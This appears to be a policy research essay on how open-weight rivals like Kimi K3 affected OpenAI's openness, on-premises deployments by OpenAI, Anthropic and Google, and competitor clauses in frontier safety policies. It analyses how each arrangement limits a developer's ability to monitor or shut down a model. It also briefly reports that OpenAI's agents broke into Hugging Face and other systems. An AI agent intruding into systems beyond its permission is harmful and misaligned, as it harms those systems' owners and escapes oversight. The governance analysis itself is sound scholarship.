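In July 2026, Kimi K3 came much closer to OpenAI's best models than earlier open models had. OpenAI's staff responded in different ways. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures and a former adviser to the Trump administration, wrote a long post about it on X. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* quotes his warning that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism", which he called a dystopian hellscape.

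Part of Ball's argument was economic. In a passage that Interconnects quotes, he called open models "inherently decelerationist" because he expected them to reduce investment in AI. Presumably he meant that companies will spend less on training models if competitors give similar ones away. This would give OpenAI a reason to keep its best models closed even if they were perfectly safe. People who want AI development to slow down might see the same effect as an argument for open models.

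According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI高管批Kimi K3开源，硅谷多方驳斥其观点* (2026), a Chinese account of a Business Insider story, Ball was also surprised that China's government still allowed companies to publish such powerful models, given the safety risks. Most of the controversy came from his guess that the Trump administration would eventually decide to create regulatory risk around Chinese open models, so that most American companies would be afraid to use them.

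David Sacks, a White House adviser on technology, said that using regulatory uncertainty as a weapon was completely unacceptable. Other critics saw a plan to protect American AI companies from competition. The it-daily article *OpenAI Executive Demands Barriers for Chinese Model Kimi K3* treated the remark as a demand. Ball replied that he had made a prediction, not a recommendation, and that he supported open models until AI became too dangerous for them. His wording in the Chinese account reads as a guess about what the administration would do. But he also called the approach the government's best strategy, so the critics' reading is understandable.

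Brockman was friendlier on 23 July, when reporters asked him about a possible US ban on Chinese open models. He did not directly oppose a ban, but he said OpenAI believed in access and that having more models was good, according to Forlini's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026). The next day, a group of technology companies published an open letter against restricting open models. OpenAI was not among the first to sign, but Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported that it joined over the weekend.

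Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) acknowledges that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that altered versions are hard to trace or reverse. It argues that defenders nevertheless need models comparable to those of attackers, and points out that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. Earlier that month, for example, OpenAI's closed models had broken into Hugging Face.

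Signing the letter seems to go against OpenAI's commercial interests. Axios notes that the company makes money by selling access to closed models, and widespread open models could reduce its profits as it prepares to go public. Forlini doubts that any of the companies acted purely on principle. She suggests that, after having to work closely with officials before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI may have worried about the government deciding which models companies could offer. The letter also required little of OpenAI, because it asks the government not to restrict open models and does not ask companies to publish any. Mozilla reports that by September, Washington had considered a ban and decided against it.

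OpenAI does not appear to have released a general-purpose successor to gpt-oss by early December 2026. Its list of releases for late September to early November includes new GPT-6 models and an image generator, but no open-weight model. In August, OpenAI still used gpt-oss-120b for the speed tests of its new chip, published in *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference*. In *Requests to open source additional OpenAI models*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user asks for a smaller open model trained on the outputs of GPT-5.5.

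If competition from Chinese open models were enough to make OpenAI publish weights, Kimi K3 should have had a stronger effect than R1 did. But it is too early to conclude that Kimi K3 had no effect, because only 142 days had passed between its launch and 5 December 2026, and OpenAI released gpt-oss 186 days after Altman's remark on Reddit.

OpenAI has meanwhile become more cautious about its strongest models. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), it rated Astra as Critical for hacking, the first model to receive that rating. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI decided that it needed stronger safeguards to release Astra, even as a closed model.

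## Did open rivals push closed developers toward on-premises products?

A hospital can run an open model on its own computers, so its patients' records never have to leave the building. In 2024, none of the leading closed developers offered this with their best models. By December 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all had products for customers who want to keep sensitive work on their own systems. Open rivals may have forced them to give up some control over their models, but the timing alone doesn't prove it.

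With most of these products, developers give up less control than the names suggest. A developer can move four things to the customer's side: the data a model reads, the tools an AI agent uses, the logs of prompts and responses, and the weights. Moving the weights can affect the developer's ability to switch the model off, while moving the logs can affect whether the developer learns of a reason to do so.

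### Data and tools

In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would work with Dell to bring Codex, its coding agent, to "hybrid and on-premises enterprise environments". This sounds as though companies will run OpenAI's models on their own Dell machines. Ihab Tarazi, a Dell executive, added to that impression by talking about deploying AI where companies keep their data, "within their premises".

But OpenAI described only connections to Dell products. Codex will connect to the Dell AI Data Platform, which many businesses use to store and organise data on their own sites. The two companies also planned to explore connecting Codex and ChatGPT Enterprise to the Dell hardware that businesses use for AI work. OpenAI did not say that the weights of its best models would leave its own hosts. If OpenAI stopped serving Codex, customers would keep their data and Dell machines but lose access to the agent.

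OpenAI lets customers install some software on machines they manage. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, define this software broadly enough that it could include weights, but customers may use it only with OpenAI's services or to connect to them. That condition suits a program that sends requests to a hosted model but makes little sense for a model that runs by itself.

The terms also forbid customers to modify the software or pass it on. OpenAI can end the licence by written notice, and the customer must then delete every copy. If OpenAI delivered weights under these terms, its ability to shut them down would depend on the customer deleting them. The customer's compliance hardly matters for software that needs OpenAI's servers, because OpenAI can stop answering the software's requests.

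In May 2026, Anthropic let customers host a different part of the work, the running of an AI agent's tools. An agent works in a loop: the model chooses a step, a tool carries it out, and the model uses the result to choose the next step. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes "self-hosted sandboxes", closed-off environments where the tools run on the customer's infrastructure. The customer's files also stay on that infrastructure, but the loop runs on Anthropic's servers. As The Decoder's *Anthropic adds self-hosted sandboxes and MCP tunnels to Claude Managed Agents* put it, the company was not handing over full control of the agent.

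Customers don't need their own hardware for this, since they can rent a sandbox from a company such as Cloudflare or Vercel. A related feature lets the agent query a customer's internal databases without exposing them to the public internet.

Under these arrangements, Anthropic keeps its full power to stop the model, and the customer gains a second way to stop the agent. If the agent starts deleting the wrong files, the customer can shut down the sandbox or block its network access without waiting for Anthropic to notice.

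### Logs

Anthropic's dispute with its customers over logs began on 9 June 2026. That day the company announced that it would keep everything users sent to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and everything the models answered, for at least 30 days, according to *Anthropic Allows Enterprise Customers Own Storage of AI Data* (2026). Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that the company did this because a capable attacker can spread an operation over many sessions and accounts, and software that checks each exchange separately and then discards it will miss the pattern.

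Many banks, hospitals and law firms could not easily let Anthropic store their data. Some must follow rules about who may see certain information, and adding another company that stores their data can mean notifying all their clients and changing contracts. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* reported that Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards on 1 September. This system lets customers keep the logs in their own cloud account, under their own encryption keys, while Anthropic's software scans them for signs of serious misuse.

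Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* quotes a customer statement from Anthropic's announcement by Munish Kumar Sharma, head of information security at Wells Fargo, who said the bank keeps custody of its data "while Anthropic operates the detection". The model does not move to the customer's premises, and the logs are not strictly on-premises either, because a customer's cloud account usually runs on machines owned by Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

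Anthropic can still cut off any of these customers, but it may be less likely to know when it should. If a customer chooses fully automated review, warnings go to the customer's own staff, and no Anthropic employee has to look at them. This works well when a thief is using a bank's stolen password, because the bank wants to stop the thief, but badly when the customer itself is misusing the model. Such misuse is unlikely at a large American bank and more plausible at a small company set up for that purpose.

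Anthropic gave up more oversight under the temporary arrangement, which let eligible customers use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero data retention until the new system was ready for them. Anthropic kept no logs of these customers' conversations, so by its own reasoning it could easily miss an attack spread over several sessions. It planned to introduce the new system in phases from autumn 2026, so some customers may have used the models for months without a safeguard that Anthropic had considered necessary in June.

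OpenAI faced the same objections. One day before Anthropic's plan became public, OpenAI presented Private Safety Processing, its own system for detecting misuse without permanently storing customers' data. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* compares it with Anthropic's system.

### When the weights move

Google put a leading closed model on customers' premises before OpenAI or Anthropic did. TechTarget's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro extends on-prem GenAI support* reported in 2025 that Gemini would be the first proprietary frontier model available this way, and that OpenAI and Anthropic did not offer their latest models on premises. Microsoft could place an interface to OpenAI's models closer to a customer's data, but not the models themselves.

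Gemini runs on Google Distributed Cloud, a version of Google's cloud services for customers' own sites that ranges in size from one server to hundreds of racks. Its two main forms are connected and air-gapped. In the connected form, Google manages the hardware in the customer's data centre, according to Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud*. The air-gapped form has no connection to outside networks.

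Google still tries to stop customers from reading the weights. Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation* cites confidential computing, hardware features that keep data encrypted in memory while a chip uses it. Remote attestation, a related technique, verifies that a machine is running approved software before it receives the keys to decrypt the model.

The cloud company Cirrascale sells a version that is even further from Google's direct control. Its chief executive, Driggers, stressed in *Google’s Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* that Cirrascale or the customer owns the hardware and that customers get the full model. If someone cuts the power, the model disappears from the machine. This protects Google's weights from a thief who carries the server away, and gives the customer, but not Google, a very simple off switch.

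Anthropic followed on 2 December 2026, when Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026) announced that Claude would run inside customers' own data centres for the first time. Customers provide the space and power for an "AI Factory", a set of machines that Amazon's cloud business, AWS, installs and operates. Wheatley's *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments* (2026) reports that customers can choose Claude Opus, Sonnet or Haiku, and in a few regions Claude Fable.

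OpenAI's models are becoming available through the same product, according to both Boero's *Pour la première fois, Claude d'Anthropic peut tourner dans le data center* (2026) and Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026). Business Quarter describes the models as proprietary, so the offer apparently goes beyond gpt-oss, which customers could already install without permission. OpenAI's weights therefore seem to be reaching customers' buildings through Amazon in December rather than through the Dell partnership in May.

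In an AI Factory, the customer's questions and Claude's answers stay on the site, but AWS still manages the machines through one of its ordinary cloud regions. AWS could presumably use that link to withdraw a model if Anthropic asked it to. *Claude on-premises* (Cornelißen, 2026) warns German companies that they will still depend on AWS and Anthropic. That dependence also means that Anthropic keeps most of its ability to shut Claude down. It is less clear whether Claude would keep running if a customer deliberately cut the connection.

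On-premises deployment weakens Anthropic's ability to monitor Claude more than its ability to withdraw it. Amazon says that companies such as Anthropic cannot see customers' content in an AI Factory, and that Amazon's own staff cannot access the chips processing that content. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards is supposed to work with Bedrock, the AWS service through which AI Factory customers use Claude, so automated checks might eventually run inside the customer's building. Without these checks, Anthropic could stop a misused copy of Claude but would probably not learn of the misuse.

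The table compares these arrangements with ordinary hosting and with publishing the weights. It assumes that the hardware protections work.

| Where the weights are | Can the developer stop the model remotely? | Can it see what users do? | Can it prevent copying of the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own hosts | Yes | Usually | Yes |
| An AWS AI Factory | Probably, through AWS | Not the content | Yes |
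| A connected Google machine | Probably | Probably not the content | Yes |
| An air-gapped Google machine | No | No | Yes |
| Published for download | No | No | No |

The last column matters most for the comparison with open models. Even on an air-gapped machine, a customer who can't read the weights can't upload the model for strangers or retrain it to remove its refusals. Google also knows who its customers are, so if it discovered a serious danger in Gemini, it could ask each of them to switch the model off, whereas OpenAI has no list of the people who hold copies of gpt-oss.

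That is still much weaker than being able to shut a model down remotely. Anthropic was able to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from everyone in June 2026, but if a foreign ministry had been running one of them on an air-gapped server, the company could only have asked the ministry to stop. A faulty update, such as the one that made GPT-4o sycophantic, would also stay in use longer on such a server, because someone would have to bring the corrected version to the site.

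An air gap limits some of the harm. An agent with no route to the internet can't break into another company's systems the way OpenAI's agents did in July. But it could still damage the customer's own network, and a person could carry dangerous instructions out of the building.

It is uncertain how long the hardware protections will hold. A customer with the machine in its own building has physical access to it and more time than a thief who attacks over a network. A customer that extracted the weights could publish them. The risk grows with the number of sites, though so far each site needs a contract and a lot of equipment.

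### Were open models the alternative?

A statement from a developer or customer that it would otherwise have used an open model would help show that open rivals pushed developers into these products. Cirrascale comes closest, advertising that regulated organisations used to have to choose between the best models and "less capable ones they could control", which in practice were mostly open models. But Cirrascale profits from Google's product, and its advertising doesn't explain why Google made it.

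Сизов (2026) makes the connection more directly in a Ukrainian news report, *AWS вперше робить Anthropic Claude доступним локально*, noting that businesses are increasingly running open models on their own hardware and that the AI Factories let Anthropic reach data centres that a closed model could not otherwise enter. This is a sensible account of how Anthropic benefits, but it is the reporter's interpretation, not a reason Anthropic gave.

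Open models now compete seriously for business customers. Gillin (2026), in *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI*, cites figures from Vercel, which runs a gateway that passes developers' requests to many models. Open models' share of the text passing through this gateway rose from 7% in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026. The head of one software company told Gillin that open models were almost as accurate as the best closed ones on ordinary business tasks.

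But these figures are weak evidence about on-premises use. Requests that pass through a gateway generally go to a hosting company, so most of these developers were not keeping their data in-house. They seem to have wanted lower prices, which an AI Factory does not obviously offer. Gillin also found that businesses were still using the best closed models, but were using cheaper ones for easier work.

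Some evidence concerns control over data as well as price. SiliconANGLE's *Open-weight AI models drive shift to data control* (2026) reported in July that businesses were reconsidering whether to give proprietary data to closed models. The article was about Together AI, which makes money by hosting open models and so has an interest in saying this.

The dispute over logs is the best evidence of what worried Anthropic. Bloomberg reported that Anthropic's internal documents described the 30-day rule as unpopular and a real business risk. Some companies were also moving from Anthropic and OpenAI to cheaper alternatives at the time. Anthropic may have worried about losing customers to open models, but it may also have worried about losing them to OpenAI, which was working on the same problem.

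Anthropic published statements from many of the customers who helped design the new system. The customers discuss regulators, client confidentiality and control of their own records, and none of them mentions an open model. This is weak evidence that open rivals had no influence, because Anthropic chose the statements and was unlikely to publish a customer's threat to switch to an open model such as Kimi.

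### Reasons that would exist anyway

Data rules would have created demand for on-premises products even if nobody had published a good open model. Akbank, a Turkish bank and early customer for Claude in an AI Factory, must follow local rules about where it keeps data. The early users of Gemini on Google's hardware were mostly similar organizations, according to SC Media's *Google brings Gemini AI to on-premises data centers*. They included three Singapore government agencies and the Japanese telecoms company KDDI.

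Cloud companies also served such customers long before strong open models appeared. AWS launched Outposts, which puts AWS machines in customers' buildings, in 2019, and Google announced Distributed Cloud in 2021. Banks and governments were already paying for databases and other software on these terms, so they naturally asked for AI on the same terms once it became useful. Google announced Gemini for Distributed Cloud within a few months of DeepSeek-R1's release, but it could build on a product already several years old.

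Amazon had another reason. It says demand has made computing capacity scarce, and that some organisations already have data-centre space and power they could use. An AI Factory lets AWS install its chips where another organisation provides the building and electricity.

The timing of Anthropic's decision also has a technical explanation. Сизов reports Amazon as saying that Anthropic agreed to on-premises use for the first time partly because of a new version of Amazon's Nitro hardware, which isolates customers' work from both AWS and the model's developer. Amazon also stresses that it met Anthropic's security requirements. Anthropic might have accepted a less secure arrangement if open rivals had been its main concern, but it may also have been under pressure and waited until it could respond without risking its weights.

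The design of the new products also suggests that they were meant more to satisfy data rules than to compete with open models. Open models offer businesses low prices, freedom to alter the model, and assurance that nobody can take it away. The new products mostly offer none of these. A customer with an AI Factory can't modify Claude's weights, may lose access if Anthropic withdraws the model, and waits three to six months for installation after preparing the site. In return, it gets a strong model that processes data where the rules require.

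Open rivals may still have had an effect, by making it more expensive for closed developers to delay an on-premises product. Suppose a bank can't legally send its records to Anthropic. Anthropic would lose a sale even if no open models existed, because the bank would go without. But since they do exist, the bank can install GLM-5.3 and build its systems around it, and Anthropic may lose the customer for years.

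On this evidence, open rivals probably led closed developers to offer on-premises products sooner, though data rules and confidentiality would have led them to offer something similar eventually. The evidence for the influence of open rivals is weaker here than for gpt-oss, where Altman named Chinese open models as a large part of the reason. Anthropic and Google kept the weights protected even inside customers' buildings, so the products don't suggest that developers now consider control worthless because open models exist. However, both companies had a commercial reason to protect the weights, whatever they thought about safety.

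## Do company safety policies loosen when a rival is less careful?

Several leading AI companies have safety policies that set out which safeguards a model needs at each level of capability, and that include a competitor clause, which makes those safeguards depend on what other companies do. Thirteen organisations had published safety policies by October 2025, and Williams and colleagues, of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), found that at least six of the policies compared the company's risk with that of competitors, openly or by implication. No company appears to have announced that it was using its clause. But in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause if it could not make its models safe enough, and gave the behaviour of other developers as a main reason.

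### OpenAI, Google and Meta

OpenAI has the most detailed clause. Its first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, contained nothing of the kind. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dates from 15 April 2025. It defines High and Critical levels of capability in biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI self-improvement, and requires safeguards at each level. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has a model at one of these levels without comparable safeguards, it may adjust its own safeguards in that area, on these conditions:

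- OpenAI judges that the change will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It stays more protective than the other developer, and shares information to back this up.

The last condition prevents OpenAI from lowering its safeguards to the level of a closed rival's. It requires much less when the rival's model is open, because users can remove an open model's safeguards, and almost any safeguards OpenAI kept would be more protective than that.

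OpenAI also takes rivals into account in its ordinary release decisions. When its internal Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are good enough to recommend release, it considers, among other things, the baseline risk from other companies' models that have crossed the same threshold. The three conditions do not apply to these decisions, so a careless rival could affect a release without OpenAI announcing anything.

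Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to OpenAI's statement that "we may adjust our requirements" if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach. The 2025 version mentions plans for another update before any model reached Critical, so the clause about rivals may have changed around the time OpenAI rated Astra Critical in September 2026.

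Google DeepMind added a vaguer condition to its safety policy in February 2025, writing that its adoption of its own safeguards "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". It removed that line in September 2025. The newer version still lets it protect a model's weights less strictly if the model's abilities are not meaningfully different from those of publicly available models with weaker security. This makes some sense, because a thief gains little by stealing abilities he can get elsewhere, especially from an open model, whose weights anyone can download.

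*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) interprets the September version more broadly, as also allowing Google to point to competitors to justify deploying a model. The evaluation lowered Google's score for how clearly it defines the risk it will tolerate, partly because Google promises to balance safety with innovation without saying how.

Meta takes other companies' models into account when deciding whether its own model is dangerous. Under its February 2025 framework, a model reaches the critical threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, which Meta defines to mean that the scenario would not occur without "this particular model".

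Suppose two companies each have a model that could help a terrorist group build a certain weapon. The group can use either one, so neither model is uniquely enabling. Neither is therefore critical under Meta's test, read literally, even if the group then builds the weapon. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies the test, so Meta may read it less literally.

Courts have faced this problem before. Williams and colleagues imagine a worker exposed to asbestos in five mines, when exposure in any two would have been enough to cause his cancer. Each owner can truthfully say that the worker would have developed cancer even without exposure in that owner's mine. Some courts would still hold every owner liable. An AI company that weakens a safeguard in response to a rival might be in a worse position than the mine owners, because it had already recognised the danger and acted on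 it.

Microsoft and Amazon also published policies in February 2025. Microsoft considers what a model adds beyond existing tools, including open-weight models. Amazon considers whether a model gives more help than public research and tools, and those tools might include other companies' models.

### Anthropic's exceptions, 2023 to 2025

Anthropic published the first policy of this type, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Even this version had an exception for an "extreme emergency". Anthropic's example was a clearly bad actor developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, when AI could help to stop it. Anthropic might then loosen its restrictions, but only in consultation with governments.

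The company broadened the exception in October 2024 to cover any case where another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic might then lower its own requirements because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". If it did, it would also acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to act.

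In 2023, Anthropic would have loosened its restrictions because its AI might help prevent a disaster, but in 2024 the reason was that its AI would make little difference to a danger that already existed. The 2024 reasoning also underlies the argument that banning a user from a closed model achieves little once an open model can replace it.

Few readers seem to have noticed the exception, which was in a footnote, as Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The summary at the front of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Many people took that commitment as binding, and Williams and Freund say that Anthropic failed to correct them.

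### The February 2026 rewrite

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with one that drops the promise to pause and separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic still promises to keep at least its existing protections against people using its models to make chemical or biological weapons, whatever anyone else does. It now recommends more demanding measures, such as protecting weights from theft by government hackers, but does not commit to taking them alone.

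The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* describes the change as a response to a collective action problem, where each company's best choice depends on what the others do. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

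This goes beyond the 2024 exception, which Anthropic justified by arguing that loosening its safeguards would add little risk. Anthropic now argued that holding back could make the world less safe. That argument depends on how much good Anthropic does by staying at the frontier, which we can't measure by comparing models. Anthropic also makes money at the frontier, so it has a financial reason to believe the argument, which may still be true.

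Anthropic (2026) also gave practical reasons. It had found it hard to tell when a model crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models are available by the time such studies finish. The company also cited the research organisation RAND, which reported that the highest standard of security for model weights is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

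Anthropic could have kept the old structure by defining future safeguards that were easy to meet, but it decided that this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

The new version has rules for when Anthropic uses rivals to justify its own decisions. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. It may conclude that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, but go ahead partly because other developers' systems pose that risk anyway. In that case, it must describe how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, must both approve the report. Anthropic can still follow a careless rival under these rules,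 but it is harder to do so quietly.

### When Anthropic still promises to hold back

An appendix to the policy contains three commitments that depend on competitors. Two of them apply only to "highly capable" models, which are those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold is also met if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the speed of AI progress, plausibly because of automation, that seems likely to lead to even faster progress.

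The table gives the commitments as they stood in version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026.

| Scenario | When it applies | What Anthropic will do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | It has a highly capable model, or will imminently, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
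| Competitors have strong safety measures | It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or soon to have one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Match or exceed those competitors' overall safety, and delay as needed until it can |
| General upleveling | It has strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

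The table has no row for a competitor that is close behind and careless. In that case Anthropic has no commitment to delay, because it is not clearly in the lead and can't show that all its competitors are safe. This is true even if every other company is careful. Anthropic also has no commitment to delay if the evidence is uncertain, because both commitments require clear or strong evidence.

Under the 2024 policy, Anthropic had to meet its own standard unless it publicly claimed an exception. Williams and Freund observe that Anthropic now starts from a lower level of protection and adds more only if other companies do or if it has a clear lead.

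Open models could make the case that Anthropic's commitments don't cover a common one. A developer that publishes weights will struggle to argue that nobody can misuse them. If an open model were going to cross the research threshold soon after one of Anthropic's, neither commitment to delay would apply. Anthropic does not define "soon". If four months counts, the usual lead of closed models over open ones is too short for either commitment to apply.

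Anthropic gave up its obligation to delay a model, but it can still choose to do so. In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. In the July version, the company says it would "strongly consider" pausing even in cases that the appendix does not cover.

### GovAI's assessment

Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first because they thought dropping the promise to pause made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They also thought an actual pause would have been a credible warning to the world, while a report that calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies deployment would attract far less attention.

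They came to think better of the new policy as they studied it. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and the footnote had made the promise conditional. If Anthropic had kept the promise, they thought, it would have either fallen behind or relied on the footnote, which would have given it a reason to argue that its added risk was small even when it wasn't. They thought it was better to drop the promise openly and publish more about its risks, as Anthropic did.

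This is a good argument for honesty about a weak promise, but it doesn't show that the promise had to be weak. Williams and Freund thought Anthropic could have committed to more, such as minimum spending on its safety goals or board approval before deploying models above a certain capability. They also noted that if only regulation can solve a collective action problem, Anthropic should have been pushing harder for it. And they worried that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own policies without publishing more in return.

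### The criticism of November 2026

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a securities filing of 10 November in which Anthropic said it had met the research threshold. Anthropic based this on its expectations for future models and on its overall rate of progress. Its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the threshold by itself, according to an Anthropic document dated the day before. The company said it was still "evaluating the implications".

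Anthropic might have a duty to delay if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon reach the same capabilities. That would be hard to claim, since OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored the same as Claude Fable 5.1 on Artificial Analysis' index in October. If OpenAI is close behind, Anthropic's obligations depend on whether Anthropic judges that OpenAI can make a strong case for the safety of its own models.

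On 18 November, a public statement called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported that its signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The signers accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cited Anthropic's February decision to drop its commitment to pause. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, also signed. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reported the institute's criticism and that Anthropic had activated part of its policy.

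Twelve days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a long essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), without presenting it as a reply. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes it as a sequel to one from September, although *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) noted that it came amid mounting criticism from people who work on AI safety. Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. But he wanted to slow down, and proposed laws to make the whole industry do so.

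Anthropic had also begun to slow down on its own. It delayed pre-training, the first large stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026). Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up.

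Amodei described Anthropic's steps as voluntary and unilateral. If so, Anthropic held back nine months after giving up its promise to pause, even though its rivals remained free to continue. A company whose policy lets it loosen its safeguards therefore won't necessarily do so. The delay was short, though, and Anthropic can end it when it likes. It may not have cost much either, since Nolan reports that the company's shares rose on the news.

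### One model against two baselines

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, by Alaga and Chen, describes a pre-AI baseline and a post-AI baseline. A policy can require strong safeguards for a model under one baseline but not the other.

Suppose a company requires strong safeguards for any model that raises a novice's chance of making a dangerous virus by more than 10 percentage points. The chance is 2% with the tools of 2021, 30% with today's best open model, and 33% with the company's new model.

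| Baseline | Chance without the new model | Chance with it | Increase | Strong safeguards required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-AI | 2% | 33% | 31 points | Yes |
| Post-AI | 30% | 33% | 3 points | No |

Nothing about the model differs between the two rows.

OpenAI uses both kinds of baseline for different decisions. Its High threshold in biology compares a model's help to novices with the tools of 2021, so a better open model cannot keep an OpenAI model below the threshold. But it can affect what OpenAI does next, because the company may consider rivals when it decides how much protection is enough. Under Meta's test, a rival's model can keep Meta's model below the threshold. For models that might help create new chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic's baseline is a world with only the best AI of 2023, which is early but not quite pre-AI.

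Researchers have argued over these choices since before most of the clauses existed. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) favours measuring the increase in risk for dangers that AI makes worse, such as cyberattacks, as long as companies also state the absolute size of the increase, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. But it warns that if companies counted the risk they expected from competitors, each might behave recklessly because it expected the others to. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rejects basing open releases on comparisons with earlier ones, calling this "a slippery slope".

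Tse and colleagues are more sympathetic to post-AI baselines. They think an open model adds minimal risk if it only offers abilities that people can already get easily elsewhere, but they accept that a comparison at release does not settle how much harm the model may cause later.

I think both sides are right about different things, as the table shows. A post-AI baseline gives a better prediction of what one release will change, but a company needs the pre-AI figure to judge whether 33% is acceptable, because it can't tell that from a change of 3 points. Alaga and Chen recommend that developers state which baseline they use and prepare to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable.

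### What the EU's Code of Practice allows

The European Union's AI Act places duties on the developers of the most capable models, and its Code of Practice describes how they can comply. The Code treats security measures, such as protecting weights from theft, separately from safety measures, which deal with harm from the model itself. Williams and colleagues think the Code lets companies compare themselves with open models when deciding on security measures, but find it less clear whether companies may do the same for safety. One of the team, Markus Anderljung, was a vice-chair in the drafting of the Code, so the ambiguity is probably in the text itself.

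There is good reason to be more lenient about security than about safety measures. If an open model can do everything a closed one can, stealing the closed model's weights gives a thief almost nothing new. Weaker safety measures would still harm people, through accidents and through criminals who would not have switched to the open model. But the case for leniency on security is limited, because a closed developer's best model is usually worth stealing for the months that it is ahead of every open one.

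OpenAI's legal paperwork does not seem to include an exception for careless rivals. In the *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), its public summary under the Code, OpenAI says it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level unless it adds enough safeguards. The section on accepting risk, where this commitment appears, makes no exception for a careless competitor. The voluntary policy therefore gives OpenAI more room than the legal one, though OpenAI still judges for itself what is acceptable.

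### How could a company check on its rival?

To use a competitor clause honestly, a company has to know what a rival's model can do and how well the rival protects it. Williams and colleagues found that none of the policies explains how the company would find this out.

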